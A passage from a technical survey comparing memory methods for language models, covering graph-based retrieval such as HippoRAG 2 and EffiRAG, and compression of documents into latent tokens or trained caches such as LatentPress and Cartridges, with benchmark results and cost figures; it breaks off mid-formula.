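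These gains looked smaller a year later, when most of the same team compared HippoRAG with plain search using a newer embedding model, NV-Embed-v2. In *From RAG to Memory*, Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025) found that plain search retrieved 69.7% of the relevant passages on MuSiQue, while HippoRAG with the same embedding model retrieved 53.2%. They think HippoRAG relied too much on names and lost the context around them.

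HippoRAG 2 makes three main changes to HippoRAG. Each passage becomes a node linked to every phrase extracted from it, so the walk can go through passages as well as names. The system compares the whole question with whole triples, rather than names with names. A language model removes irrelevant triples before the walk starts. If no triples remain, the system uses plain vector search instead.

Averaged over three multi-hop tests, the full system found 87.1% of the relevant passages in its top five results. When its changes were undone one at a time, this share fell to 74.6% with a return to matching names, 81.0% without the passage nodes, and 86.4% without the filter. The filter therefore adds only 0.7 percentage points, and it requires an extra language model call for every question.

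HippoRAG 2 is the first of these graph systems to match good plain search on every test. Its average F1 over seven tests was 59.8, against 57.0 for NV-Embed-v2 alone, 53.1 for HippoRAG and 49.6 for GraphRAG. Its lead over NV-Embed-v2 was 9.5 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.9 on MuSiQue, but only 0.2 on both HotpotQA and NarrativeQA.

The same paper looked at 100 questions for which HippoRAG 2 missed at least one relevant passage. The graph was at fault in only 2% of them, where no phrase from the relevant passages lay within one step of the starting nodes. In half of the 100 questions, at least half of the starting nodes came from the relevant passages, but the walk still ranked other passages higher. This suggests that better search would help this system more than a better graph.

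### Notes that change over time

Mem0 and A-Mem, both from 2025, apply the idea to chat assistants, where the source text grows with every conversation and facts go out of date.

Mem0 has a language model extract short facts from each new exchange, such as "lives in Leeds". It searches the store for similar facts and has the model choose whether to add the new fact, update or delete an old one, or do nothing. If the user moves to York, the entry changes. A variant also keeps the facts as a graph, and marks outdated relations as invalid instead of deleting them.

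A-Mem stores each exchange as a note with keywords, tags and a short description that a language model writes. When a new note comes in, the model decides which older notes to link it to and may rewrite their descriptions in light of the new one.

Both suit a store that people keep adding to. A fixed document needs no updates, and each rewrite of the store could lose a detail. For example, if Mem0 replaces Leeds with York as the user's home, the assistant can no longer say where the user used to live unless the chat log is kept elsewhere.

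### Graph against plain retrieval

The comparisons with plain retrieval agree on one main point, which is that graphs help with questions that join several facts and not with questions about one fact. GraphRAG-Bench, the test that Xiang and colleagues built, separates the two most clearly. It uses novels from before the twentieth century and a set of medical guidelines, and has four types of question. Fact questions ask for one detail. Reasoning questions chain several details, summary questions combine scattered information, and creative ones ask the model to do something like retell a scene as a newspaper article. A selection of the accuracy scores (%), with GPT-4o-mini as the model:

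| Text | Type of question | Plain retrieval, reranked | GraphRAG | LightRAG | HippoRAG 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novels | Fact | 60.9 | 49.3 | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| Novels | Reasoning | 42.9 | 50.9 | 49.1 | 53.4 |
| Novels | Summary | 51.3 | 64.4 | 48.9 | 64.1 |
| Novels | Creative | 38.3 | 39.1 | 23.8 | 48.3 |
| Medical | Fact | 64.7 | 38.6 | 63.3 | 66.3 |
| Medical | Reasoning | 58.6 | 47.0 | 61.3 | 62.0 |
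| Medical | Summary | 65.8 | 41.9 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| Medical | Creative | 60.6 | 53.1 | 67.9 | 68.1 |

On reasoning questions, HippoRAG 2 beats plain retrieval by 10 points on the novels and by 3 on the guidelines. The smaller gain on the guidelines is surprising, because Xiang and colleagues included them expecting their strict hierarchy to favour graphs. Plain retrieval probably left less room for improvement there, since it found 86% of the evidence for reasoning questions, compared with only 64% in the novels. GraphRAG did well on the novels and badly on the guidelines, so whether a graph helps with reasoning depends on the system and the text.

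Han and colleagues found the same split. On Natural Questions, where one passage usually has the answer, plain retrieval had the best F1, 64.8, against 61.0 for HippoRAG 2. On HotpotQA, HippoRAG 2 led with 63.0 against 60.0. The largest difference was on the questions in MultiHop-RAG that compare the timing of events. Plain retrieval got 30.7% of these right, GraphRAG's local search 50.6%, and its global search 53.3%. But when the documents didn't contain the answer, global search recognized this only 19% of the time, against 96% for plain retrieval. A summary of a whole community nearly always contains something that sounds relevant, and the reader model uses it.

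Some of GraphRAG's advantage on multi-hop questions comes from its longer prompts. On MultiHop-RAG, it sent the reader 9,770 tokens per question, while plain retrieval sent 3,631. When Han and colleagues gave plain retrieval enough extra chunks to match that length, its accuracy with the larger reader rose from 65.8% to 71.0%, close to GraphRAG's 71.2%. GraphRAG still led on timing questions, 49.1% to 43.7%, so the graph itself seems to give a small advantage on this narrow type of question.

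On longer inputs, HippoRAG 2 beat plain retrieval on LongBench-v2 questions about several documents, 40.3% to 35.1%, but lost on questions about a single document, 33.8% to 37.5%. These percentages fit groups of 77 and 80 questions, which would make the gaps four and three questions. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations spread over many sessions, HippoRAG 2 scored 0.525 overall and plain retrieval 0.511, with the largest gain on questions that draw on more than one session. None of these gains is big enough to justify much extra cost.

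Zhou and colleagues found that graph systems that gave the reader only entities and relations, without the original chunks, mostly scored below plain retrieval on specific questions. On PopQA, a set of simple questions about less famous people and things, one such system answered 17.1% correctly, compared with 60.8% for plain retrieval and 28.6% for the reader with no documents. The researchers conclude that keeping the original chunks is crucial for such questions because the questions and answers come from the text. RAPTOR, a tree of summaries that groups similar chunks and also stores the chunks themselves, was the most accurate existing system on most of their tests.

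Han and colleagues measured the effect by running the same graph system with and without the source text. On Natural Questions, its F1 was 34.3 with triples alone and 50.3 with triples and their source text.

Keeping the chunks isn't always enough. LightRAG keeps them, but on HotpotQA Zhou and colleagues found it no better than the reader with no documents (35.6% against 35.5%), while plain retrieval got 50.8%. The HippoRAG 2 and TERAG papers both tested LightRAG on HotpotQA with the same 70-billion-parameter reader, but its F1 was 2.4 in the first and 44.9 in the second. Both scores are below the 47.3 that this reader gets without documents. A score of 2.4 suggests that something in the set-up broke, perhaps the format of the answers. Several graph systems fail in a similar way in the tests of LatentGraphMem, a later design that stores its graph as vectors.

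Plain retrieval and graphs also fail on different questions. With the smaller reader on MultiHop-RAG, GraphRAG correctly answered 13.6% of questions that plain retrieval got wrong, and plain retrieval correctly answered 11.6% that GraphRAG got wrong. Han and colleagues gave the reader the results of both, which improved on the best single method by 6.4% with the larger reader. Having a language model choose one method for each question improved on the best single method by only 1.1%, though it took less computation than using both.

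Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o compare pairs of answers to broad questions that have no single right answer. GraphRAG's global search usually did best. It beat plain retrieval on 81% of the questions for one mixed set of texts, but the margin was much smaller on others, and model judges have biases. Microsoft built GraphRAG for such questions, and few plain retrieval systems are designed for them.

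### What graphs cost

Building a graph is expensive because a language model has to read every chunk and write out its facts as triples. Output tokens cost more than input tokens, and a list of triples can be nearly as long as the passage it came from. For LongBench-v2, Han and colleagues counted 32.9 million tokens in total for plain retrieval, nearly all of them processed by the cheap embedding model. HippoRAG 2 used 220.6 million, of which a language model processed 184.5 million to build the graph.

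The number of tokens used to extract a graph varies a lot between designs. In TERAG's comparison on the passages of MuSiQue, LightRAG used 86.8 million tokens, AutoSchemaKG, which extracts triples, used 16.7 million, and TERAG used 3.0 million. TERAG extracts only names and general concepts, with no relations, and links any two that occur in the same passage. It was about as accurate as LightRAG on MuSiQue and well ahead of it on 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA.

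TERAG's low cost came with some loss of accuracy. AutoSchemaKG with HippoRAG's search scored 5 to 7 F1 points higher on every test. On HotpotQA, TERAG scored 59.8, below the 63.4 of BM25, which is cheaper still because it needs no language model to build its index.

Extraction can still be cheap with a small model. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, at a discount for overnight processing, to extract triples from all 11,656 MuSiQue passages for under $2. By contrast, Xiao and colleagues cite an estimate of $33,000 for indexing 5 gigabytes of legal documents with a graph method.

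Reading the graph also uses tokens every time someone asks a question. Xiang and colleagues describe prompts for GraphRAG's global search that grow from 7,800 tokens on easy questions to 40,000 on hard ones. But their table of averages lists about 331,000 tokens for global search and 100,000 for LightRAG, against 879 for plain retrieval and 1,008 for HippoRAG 2 on the novels. The higher figure for global search is close to what Zhou and colleagues measured. The 40,000 may be the size of a single prompt and the 331,000 the total over all the partial answers, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Either way, global search loses the main economic benefit of having a memory, since 331,000 tokens is more than many whole documents contain.

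### Using the graph to find passages

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (September 2026) asked in *When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?* whether graphs justify this expense. They built a deliberately simple system, EffiRAG, in which a language model reads each chunk once and extracts entities and relations. The system links each entity and relation to its source chunk and writes no community summaries. For each question, it retrieves up to 16 entities, 16 relations and 8 chunks by vector similarity, then follows the links to add up to 4 more chunks.

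The system then fits the best of this material into a fixed number of tokens, 3,000 by default. It lists the names and noun phrases in the question and repeatedly picks the item that covers the most of those not yet covered, per token, until nothing else fits. The reader receives the selected relations and the original text.

The test used 20 documents from four fields (agriculture, computer science, law and a mixed group) and 120 broad questions written by a language model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the answers. GPT-4o-mini compared each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. A system won a question only if it won both comparisons. Costs include every call to a commercial language model, for building the store and for answering the questions.

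| System compared with EffiRAG ($0.408) | EffiRAG won | EffiRAG lost | Undecided | Cost of that system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LightRAG, both searches | 93 | 7 | 20 | $0.952 |
| PathRAG, which retrieves paths through a graph | 39 | 26 | 55 | $0.954 |
| Plain retrieval | 58 | 15 | 47 | $0.139 |
| HyDE | 51 | 20 | 49 | $0.194 |
| Keyword and vector search combined | 43 | 21 | 56 | $0.145 |
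| EffiRAG with no language model for extraction | 44 | 26 | 50 | $0.226 |

EffiRAG beat LightRAG, scoring 0.858 over all the questions, where 0.5 is a tie. It cost 43% as much but took longer to answer, 1,163 seconds in total against 888. Among pairs of answers of similar length it still scored 0.682, so its win didn't depend on longer answers seeming more impressive.

The comparison with plain retrieval is closer. EffiRAG costs about three times as much and won 58 questions to 15, with 47 undecided. Against combined keyword and vector search, which costs almost the same as plain retrieval, more questions were undecided than EffiRAG won. A team that already runs a good combined search would therefore pay nearly three times as much to switch to EffiRAG, and would get better answers to about a third of its questions and worse answers to about a sixth.

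The cost gap between EffiRAG and plain retrieval depends on how many questions people ask. Extraction is a one-time expense that accounts for roughly $0.18 of EffiRAG's $0.408, judging by the version without it. Over thousands of questions about the same documents, EffiRAG would cost less than twice as much as plain retrieval.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues also varied the token budget, this time comparing EffiRAG's answers with those from full-context generation:

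| Budget | Tokens used on average | Win rate against full context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,500 | 1,231 | 0.208 |
| 2,000 | 1,694 | 0.317 |
| 3,000 | 2,442 | 0.367 |
| 4,500 | 3,147 | 0.375 |

Going from 1,500 to 3,000 tokens helped a lot, but going to 4,500 won only one more question out of 120. The paper therefore uses 3,000, which it describes as practical but doesn't claim is the best value. It doesn't report how many questions were undecided here, so a win rate of 0.375 could mean that full context was better or that the two were about equal.

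The test's 20 documents made only 68 chunks, or about 17 per field, so a system that can retrieve 8 to 12 of them has hardly any searching to do. Results were similar in larger versions with 10 and 20 documents per field. EffiRAG, with an added filter that skips unpromising chunks before extraction, beat LightRAG by 82 to 10 and by 76 to 11, at less than a quarter of the cost. The paper doesn't report results for plain retrieval at these sizes, where finding the right chunks is harder and a graph might help more.

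On questions with definite answers, EffiRAG and HippoRAG 2 performed about equally well. Across 300 multi-hop questions, EffiRAG's F1 was 0.583 and HippoRAG 2's was 0.570, while the model judge rated HippoRAG 2 slightly higher.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues conclude that a graph should be used to locate passages, and that answers should come from the original text. A relation like "tenant may end lease" can lead to the right clause, but it omits the notice period, the exceptions and any "not". They tested this by removing the source chunks from a more elaborate version of their system, which left the reader with only the extracted material. That halved the cost, but the judge preferred the version with the chunks in 195 of 240 comparisons. Most of the other features they removed, such as query expansion and hints about repeated entities, made little difference.

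HippoRAG used the same division of labour two years earlier. Dividing the work this way also makes a missing fact less harmful. If the extractor overlooks the 2003 date, a reader that sees only triples can't answer the question about the documentaries, but a system that uses the graph to find chunk 340 still can, as long as the extractor recorded something else from that chunk, such as the title of the series.

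## Compressing the document into latent tokens before the question is asked

A graph that locates passages still gives the language model ordinary text, and the model has to process every word of it. This may be wasteful, because people don't normally read the prompt. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *LatentPress* that text is convenient for people and lets different systems exchange information, but that a model doesn't need its stored context to be readable by humans. If the store holds vectors, one vector can stand for several words, which shortens the model's input.

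In principle, a latent token can carry much more information than a token of ordinary text. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba and the main reader in that paper, has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so identifying one takes about 17 bits. Inside the model, each token is a vector of 3,584 numbers. Ordinary text uses only about 150,000 of the possible vectors, while a latent token can be any of them. But the reader learned to read from the vectors that stand for text, so it may not be able to use most of the others.

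### Where a vector can enter the model

Vectors can enter a model at three places. The simplest is the input, where the software puts the stored vectors directly in front of the embeddings of the question:

input = [m(1), ..., m(p), embeddings of the question]

The model treats each m like any other token, computing a query, a key and a value for it from the first layer on. Standard serving programs such as vLLM already support this, as Li, McLeish and colleagues (2026) point out in *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*.

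The second place to put latent tokens is the key-value cache. The store then holds a key and a value per layer for each position, or 72 vectors in a model with 36 layers, and the reader starts on the question as if it had just read some text. A latent token in the input also becomes 72 vectors once the model has processed it, so the two take up the same space on the chip. However, a stored cache can contain keys and values that no input would ever produce.

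The third place is a single attention layer near the end of the model. *Prometheus Mind* (Wind, 2026) stores facts for Qwen3-4B and inserts the retrieved fact at layer 35 of 36, a method chosen after four others had failed. Adding the fact's averaged embeddings to the model's internal vectors did nothing, and neither did a trained projection. Replacing the internal vectors late in the model made it repeat a name in a loop ("Mark Mark Mark"). An injector trained end to end got every training example right but every new one wrong.

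Wind gives a plausible explanation for why a frozen model ignores injected signals. The model has only ever processed its own internal vectors, and vectors made by an outside component don't resemble them. The paper also says that "the frozen model learns to ignore injected signals", which can't be literally true because a frozen model doesn't learn.

The successful method adds one extra key and value at layer 35 while the model writes the first token of its answer. The value is a row of the model's output matrix, scaled up to the size of the internal vectors. This matrix turns the last internal vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each row belongs to one token, so the row for "chef" is the direction that makes the model write "chef". This method gave the right answer for seven of eight new facts, compared with none for a trained encoder.

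The whole system answered 94.4% of the 54 easiest test cases and 19.4% of the 36 hardest. It can insert only one token, so it can't give an answer like "New York". More importantly, the memory has to compute the answer by itself, and the reader only outputs it. To compare the release dates of two documentaries, a reader needs the dates early enough to use them, and only one layer is left after layer 35.

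### How LatentPress writes its vectors

The first well-known compression methods trained models as large as the reader. Gist tokens (2023) fine-tunes a whole language model to compress a prompt into a few special tokens, whose key-value cache then replaces the prompt. AutoCompressor (2023) reads a long text in pieces and, after each piece, writes vectors that summarise what it has read so far. ICAE, the in-context autoencoder (2023), keeps the reader frozen and trains an adapted copy of a language model to write the memory vectors.

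LatentPress (September 2026) also keeps the reader frozen, but trains much less. It has copies of the reader's first two layers, which stay frozen too, and a single trainable matrix called the adapter:

c = output of the two copied layers

h(i) = E(i) combined with A · c(i)

m(j) = average of h(i) over k neighbouring tokens

E(i) is the ordinary embedding of token i, c(i) is the version of it that comes out of the two layers, and A is the adapter. A starts as the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and changes during training. For Qwen2.5-7B, A has 12.8 million weights, about 0.2% as many as the reader. The number k is the compression ratio, so at k = 8 every eight tokens become one vector.

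The two borrowed layers matter because a plain average loses word order. Qwen models split years into single digits, so 1993 and 1939 would have the same average. The layers adjust each token's vector based on the tokens before it, which makes the second 9 in 1993 different from the second 9 in 1939. Li and colleagues measured how much such context helps in a larger compressor at 16 times compression, using RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding planted facts in a long text. Accuracy at 4,000 tokens was 24.9% when the compressor read each block of 16 tokens in isolation and 58.4% when it read 256 tokens at a time.

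Xu and colleagues train A by comparing what the reader predicts from the compressed text with what it predicts from the full text:

L = L_rec + L_KL

L_rec = −(1/N) Σ over t of log p_comp(y(t))

L_KL = (1/N) Σ over t of KL(p_full(t) ‖ p_comp(t))

Here y(t) is the token at position t of a target text with N tokens, and p_comp(t) and p_full(t) are the reader's probabilities at that position with the compressed and the full context. The first loss, for reconstruction, is small when the reader can predict the right tokens from the vectors. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same, so minimizing it brings the reader's predictions closer to those it would make with the full text. The error passes back through the reader and the averaging step to A, the only part that changes.

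For the chat experiments, training took 1,000 steps on text from 2,000 general conversations, with no questions about them. Training the two borrowed layers as well made the results worse. At the highest compression, accuracy on the test described next fell from 0.504 to 0.438.

### Chat histories, with the evidence supplied

Xu and colleagues tested LatentPress on LongMemEval, which has 500 questions. They gave the reader only the chat sessions that contain the answer, so the system didn't have to search for them. The main version of LatentPress compresses only the assistant's messages and keeps the user's messages as ordinary word embeddings.

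| What the reader received | Compression ratio | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The relevant sessions, uncompressed | 1 | 0.490 |
| User's words, assistant's messages compressed 8 times | 4.62 | 0.476 |
| User's words, assistant's messages compressed 16 times | 6.27 | 0.478 |
| User's words, assistant's messages compressed 32 times | 7.70 | 0.504 |
| Everything compressed equally | 4 to 16 | 0.06 to 0.12 |
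| User's words only | 9.6 | 0.217 |
| User's words, assistant's messages averaged 8 to 1 with no training | 4.62 | 0.325 |
| Assistant's words, user's messages compressed 8 times | 1.10 | 0.087 |
| ICAE | 4.12 | 0.452 |
| Summary written by a language model | 12.06 | 0.184 |

The main result is a score of 0.504 at 7.7 times compression, against 0.490 for the uncompressed sessions. The two are tied, since the standard deviation over five training runs was 0.024. With Qwen3-8B, a stronger reader, the compressed version stayed below the uncompressed one.

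The result also depends mostly on text that LatentPress doesn't compress. The "user's words only" row has a ratio of 9.6, so the user wrote about a tenth of the tokens. At an overall ratio of 7.7, those words make up about four-fifths of the memory that the reader receives, and the latent tokens make up the rest.

LatentPress almost stops working when it compresses everything equally, scoring 0.06 to 0.12 on LongMemEval. A reader that declined every question would score about the same as the low end of that range, because the chats don't answer some of the questions and the right response is to say so. The scores on this group are consistent with 30 such questions, or 6% of the test. Swapping the roles did just as badly, even though the reader then had the assistant's side of every chat word for word.

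The latent tokens do contribute something. Accuracy was 0.217 with only the user's words, 0.325 with an untrained average of the assistant's messages added, and 0.476 with the trained version. Xu and colleagues don't break these controls down by type of question, so it is unclear where the assistant's messages helped. Still, the latent tokens seem to work as background for facts that the reader gets in words, rather than as a replacement for them.

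### Long documents

A contract or a novel has no user whose words are obviously the ones to keep. For six question-answering sets from LongBench, Xu and colleagues therefore compressed the whole text at one rate. They also trained the adapter on questions and answers this time, in two ways. One version learned from questions about chats, like those in LongMemEval, and the other from the training questions of five of the six LongBench sets. The scores are F1, in percent:

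| Reader | Training questions | Full text | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | About chats | 43.8 | 45.1 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | From the test's domain | 43.8 | 49.1 | 43.8 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | About chats | 30.8 | 32.8 | 24.4 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | From the test's domain | 30.8 | 39.6 | 36.9 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | About chats | 47.9 | 49.9 | 37.1 | 30.3 |
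| Qwen2.5-14B | From the test's domain | 47.9 | 58.0 | 52.2 | 40.3 |

Without training on the test's domain, fourfold compression roughly matches the accuracy of the full text, and higher compression reduces accuracy. With that training, the compressed versions beat the full text at fourfold compression and match or beat it at eightfold.

Compressing a text can't add information, so the ten-point gain for Qwen2.5-14B at 4 times compression must have another cause. Shorter inputs may be easier for the reader model to use. But F1 on short answers also drops when the reader uses too many words, and the adapter can learn vectors that prompt it to answer in the style that scores well. The full-text reader had no such training. A fair control would give it the full text plus a small trained component, which Xu and colleagues didn't try.

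Equal compression also seems to be usable only when the adapter has been trained on questions. On LongMemEval, where the adapter had seen only general conversations, equal compression by a factor of 4 was close to useless. But the tests differ in other ways, so this is suggestive at best.

As compression increases, the reader starts to label answerable questions "unanswerable", repeat itself or write nothing. Those failures are easy to notice, but a wrong answer can also look normal. In one example the reader wrote "Homeless" when the right answer was "guest in the home of the Mulvilles". Xu and colleagues acknowledge that vectors are harder to debug than text.

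On an H100 chip, LatentPress writes the memory for one conversation in 43 milliseconds, compared with 350 to 700 milliseconds for ICAE. Answering a LongBench question takes under half a second at 8 times compression, compared with 2.4 to 4.1 seconds with the full text.

### Cartridges: a cache trained for each document

LatentPress uses one adapter to compress any text. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a separate memory for each document. It sets aside a key-value cache with room for p tokens, where p is much smaller than the length of the document, and adjusts the cache's keys and values directly.

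The obvious way to train the cache is to have the reader predict the document's text from it, word by word. The reader then memorises the document perfectly, with 107 times less memory than the ordinary cache needs, but does badly on anything other than reciting it. In Stanford HAI's *Offline Studying Shrinks the Cost of Contextually Aware AI*, Eyuboglu says that "you'd only be able to regurgitate it".

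The solution, which the team calls self-study, has two steps. First, the reader model sees one part of the document at a time and makes up questions and answers about it. Second, the cache is adjusted so that the reader, with the cache and without the document, gives the same probabilities to each next token as it would with that part of the document in its prompt:

L(Z) = Σ over i of KL(F(next token | part, x before i) ‖ F_Z(next token | x before i))

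Here x is one of the made-up conversations, F is the frozen reader, and F_Z is the same reader with the cache Z loaded. The second loss in LatentPress uses the same idea.

On documents of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, the trained caches matched the quality of full context with 38.6 times less memory on average, and one chip could produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. The method also works on documents that don't fit in the context window. In one test, the model translates from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, using a 484,000-token textbook. Llama-8B's context window holds about 128,000 tokens. With a cache trained on the whole textbook, the model scored 11 points higher on chrF, a measure of how many short character sequences match the reference translation, than with the textbook's first 130,000 tokens in its prompt.

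The drawback is the training time. Li and colleagues put it at about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips, or four chip-hours, for one document collection and an 8-billion-parameter reader. LatentPress needs a fraction of a second. *Cartridges++* (2026), a later version, uses between 130,000 and 640,000 synthetic question-answer pairs per dataset. When the document changes, the cache needs more training. This can be worthwhile for a textbook that thousands of students query, but not for a contract that somebody asks about twice.

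Reusing the ordinary cache of the full text avoids this training, but for Llama 70B that cache takes 84 GB at 128,000 tokens, which limits how many users one machine can serve.

Loading many separately trained caches together can also reduce accuracy. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that such caches could be loaded together, but according to *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026), they showed this only for pairs. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) tested 20 patient records with five-option multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell from 73.6% with only the right patient's cache loaded to 26.0% with all 20 loaded, below the 37.5% that the reader gets with no records.

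They address this by loading other documents' caches alongside the right one during part of the training, so that each cache works better when others are present. Accuracy with all 20 loaded then rose to 77.8%, compared with 87.4% for a reader with the right patient's full record. But adding a document now means training its cache together with others, which loses some of the convenience of separate caches.

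How far a cache can shrink depends on the text. In the same study, compressing patient records 100-fold instead of twofold lowered accuracy only from 81.1% to 77.3%. On company earnings reports full of tables, the same change lowered it from 62.7% to 23.0%, compared with 66.8% for the full report. This loss came even though Hardalov and colleagues had improved how the questions are generated. They found that the original procedure produced questions mostly about the prose and neglected the figures in the tables. Graphs have a similar problem. If no self-study question covers when *Walking with Cavemen* came out, nothing in the training makes the cache keep the year.

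### What freezing the reader costs

Cartridges and LatentPress both leave the reader's weights unchanged. Li and colleagues trained the reader together with the encoder that compresses the document, in models they call Latent Context Language Models (June 2026). The encoder has 0.6 billion weights and the reader has 4 billion. The encoder processes 1,024 tokens at a time and averages its final vectors in groups of 4, 8 or 16. A small network then converts each average into a latent token for the reader's input. Apart from the encoder's size, this compression method is similar to LatentPress.

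Training has four stages. The first trains only the small network between the two models, the second adds the encoder, and the third adds the reader, with small changes to its weights. The fourth trains all three parts on instructions, long documents and reasoning problems. Each model was trained on nearly 400 billion tokens. Training all three parts together from the start worked less well, because a reader that hasn't adapted to latent tokens produces large, disruptive corrections.

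Early in the project, Li and colleagues also tried keeping the reader frozen, or changing it only slightly. They report that these versions "substantially underperform" full training, but give no scores for the frozen ones. They also found that a model trained only to reproduce the compressed text learns to do that almost perfectly but can't do anything else. Something similar happened with the simplest training method for Cartridges.

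The main results are below, in percent. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems in which nearly every word matters, and LongHealth is a set of questions about patient records.

| Test | Original model, full text | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | 94.5 | 93.4 | 89.2 | 77.0 |
| RULER, 16,000 tokens | 93.5 | 90.9 | 85.8 | 67.0 |
| LongBench, English and code | 45.3 | 45.6 | 41.7 | 38.3 |
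| LongHealth, five records | 76.8 | 74.8 | 70.8 | 66.3 |
| GSM8K | 93.3 | 89.2 | 87.8 | 81.3 |

Compressing by a factor of 4 loses little. At a factor of 16, the losses are largest where exact strings matter. On one RULER task, which hides a long random code among many similar ones, the score at 16,000 tokens fell from 99.8% to 34.4%.

Methods that delete entries from an ordinary cache remain competitive at mild compression. One of them, KVzip, matched or beat the new models on most of these tests at 4 times compression, but scored zero on GSM8K at 16 times. The new models are much faster because the deletion methods need the reader to process the full text first. For a 64,000-token input at 16 times compression, the new model began answering after 0.21 seconds. Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model reading the full text, took 0.81 seconds and was far less accurate on LongHealth, at 22.5%.

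The tests by Li and colleagues include the six LongBench sets that Xu and colleagues used, which allows a rough comparison of frozen and trained readers. The table gives each system's average score on those six sets as a share of its original reader's score with the full text. The ranges for LatentPress cover its three readers.

| System | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LatentPress, trained on questions about chats | 103–106% | 77–93% | 63–75% |
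| LatentPress, trained on the test's domain | 112–129% | 100–120% | 84–86% |
| Latent Context Language Models | 108% | 101% | 96% |

At 4 times compression, freezing the reader doesn't seem to lower scores on these tests. At 16 times, the trained reader keeps nearly all of its score but the frozen ones don't. This comparison can't isolate the effect of freezing, because the systems' training also differed. LatentPress trained 13 to 26 million weights, depending on the reader, for 1,000 steps, while the other system trained billions of weights on hundreds of billions of tokens, some of them from HotpotQA, one of the six test sets. A frozen reader with a much larger, longer-trained compressor might close some of the gap.

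Cartridges suggest that a frozen reader can answer questions well from heavily compressed memory if that memory is trained for the particular document. On QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on stories and articles, Hardalov and colleagues got 76.4% with a frozen reader at 100 times compression, against 82.5% with the full text. Good vectors for a frozen reader therefore exist, at least in the key-value cache. It is harder to build a compressor that finds them in one pass, without hours of training for each document. Passage retrieval has a similar problem with question vectors.

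A drawback of training the reader is that it produces a different model. Li and colleagues tested theirs on uncompressed text to see how much it had changed. It did slightly better than the original on LongBench, but on RULER it lost 0.2 to 1.6 points at 4,000 tokens and 2.0 to 4.4 at 16,000. These losses are small, but the check covers only two benchmarks, so anyone who relies on the original model for other work would have to test the trained one on that work.

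### Expanding a chunk on demand

Li and colleagues also tried letting the model look up the original text when the latent tokens aren't enough. They split the document into chunks of 1,024 tokens, number each chunk, and compress it 16-fold, to 64 latent tokens. The model gets all the compressed chunks at once, plus a tool called "expand". When it calls the tool with a chunk's number, the software adds that chunk's original text to the prompt.

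For the documentary question, the reader might be able to identify from the vectors that one chunk is about *Life in the Freezer* and another about *Walking with Cavemen*, but not the year of either. It could then expand both chunks and read the dates. MemoRAG divides the work in a similar way, but here the reader picks the chunks itself, so the question and the passage don't need similar embeddings.

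On eight RULER tasks that involve finding planted facts, expansion raised the average score from 80.9% to 99.4% at 4,000 tokens, from 75.9% to 99.1% at 8,000, and from 69.6% to 95.1% at 16,000. But these documents have only about 4, 8 and 16 chunks, and the reader could call the tool up to 16 times at the two shorter lengths and 32 times at the longest, so it could have expanded every chunk. The scores alone therefore don't show that the reader can use the vectors to choose the chunks it needs. A better test would use a document with hundreds of chunks and allow only a few calls.

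## Forming latent tokens for each question

The expand tool lets the reader recover a detail after the question arrives, but the latent tokens are the same for every question, so most of their content is irrelevant to any given question. A system that forms latent tokens after seeing the question should need far fewer of them.

A memory is meant to avoid processing the whole document after the question arrives. Question-conditioned designs avoid most of that computation by splitting the work. Before the question, an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, as in passage retrieval. After the question, a small trained network turns some or all of those vectors into a few latent tokens. This second step takes little compute because it handles one vector per chunk instead of every word. But it can only use information the embeddings kept, so if the vector for chunk 340 has lost the year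 2003, the network can't recover it, even with the question.

### xRAG: one passage as one token

An early version of this idea came from Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *xRAG*. Their system searches for the passage closest to the question, as usual, but then gives the reader the passage's embedding instead of its text:

input = [W(x), embeddings of the question]

Here x is the embedding already used in the search, and W is a two-layer network that converts it into a vector of the reader's input size. Only W is trained, and it has 0.46% as many weights as the reader, Mistral 7B. In the first stage of training, the reader paraphrases a passage from this one vector. The second stage uses about a million examples of question answering and summarisation, with one loss on the answer and another that pulls the reader's predictions towards those it makes with the passage's full text. LatentPress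 later combined two similar losses.

With passages of about 175 tokens, Mistral averaged 36.5 over six tasks with no passage, 43.6 with the passage's text and 42.5 with the single token. The token kept more than four-fifths of the text's benefit. On HotpotQA's multi-hop questions, it kept only about 60%, with scores of 27.0 with no passage, 38.8 with the text and 34.1 with the token.

The single token also did less harm when the search found the wrong passage. With a larger reader, Mixtral 8x7B, adding a passage as text led to wrong answers on about a quarter of the questions that the reader had answered correctly without it. Cheng and colleagues found that xRAG caused fewer of these errors, but it also corrected fewer wrong answers, especially on multi-hop questions.

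xRAG uses only the top passage. For the question of which documentary came first, that supplies one release date at best.

### How Memorilla reads the whole store

Memorilla (October 2026), the system that Fallahpour and colleagues built, reads the embeddings of all the chunks and produces 16 latent tokens. The write step is the same as for passage retrieval. A frozen embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, turns each of the N chunks into a vector of 2,560 numbers, and the store Z is the stack of these vectors:

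Z = [E(chunk 1), ..., E(chunk N)]

The read step starts from 16 learned vectors, called slots, which are the same for every document and every question. It then updates the slots using the question, updates them twice more using the document, and converts them to the reader's input size:

S = LayerNorm(S0 + Attn(S0, E(question)))

then, two times over:

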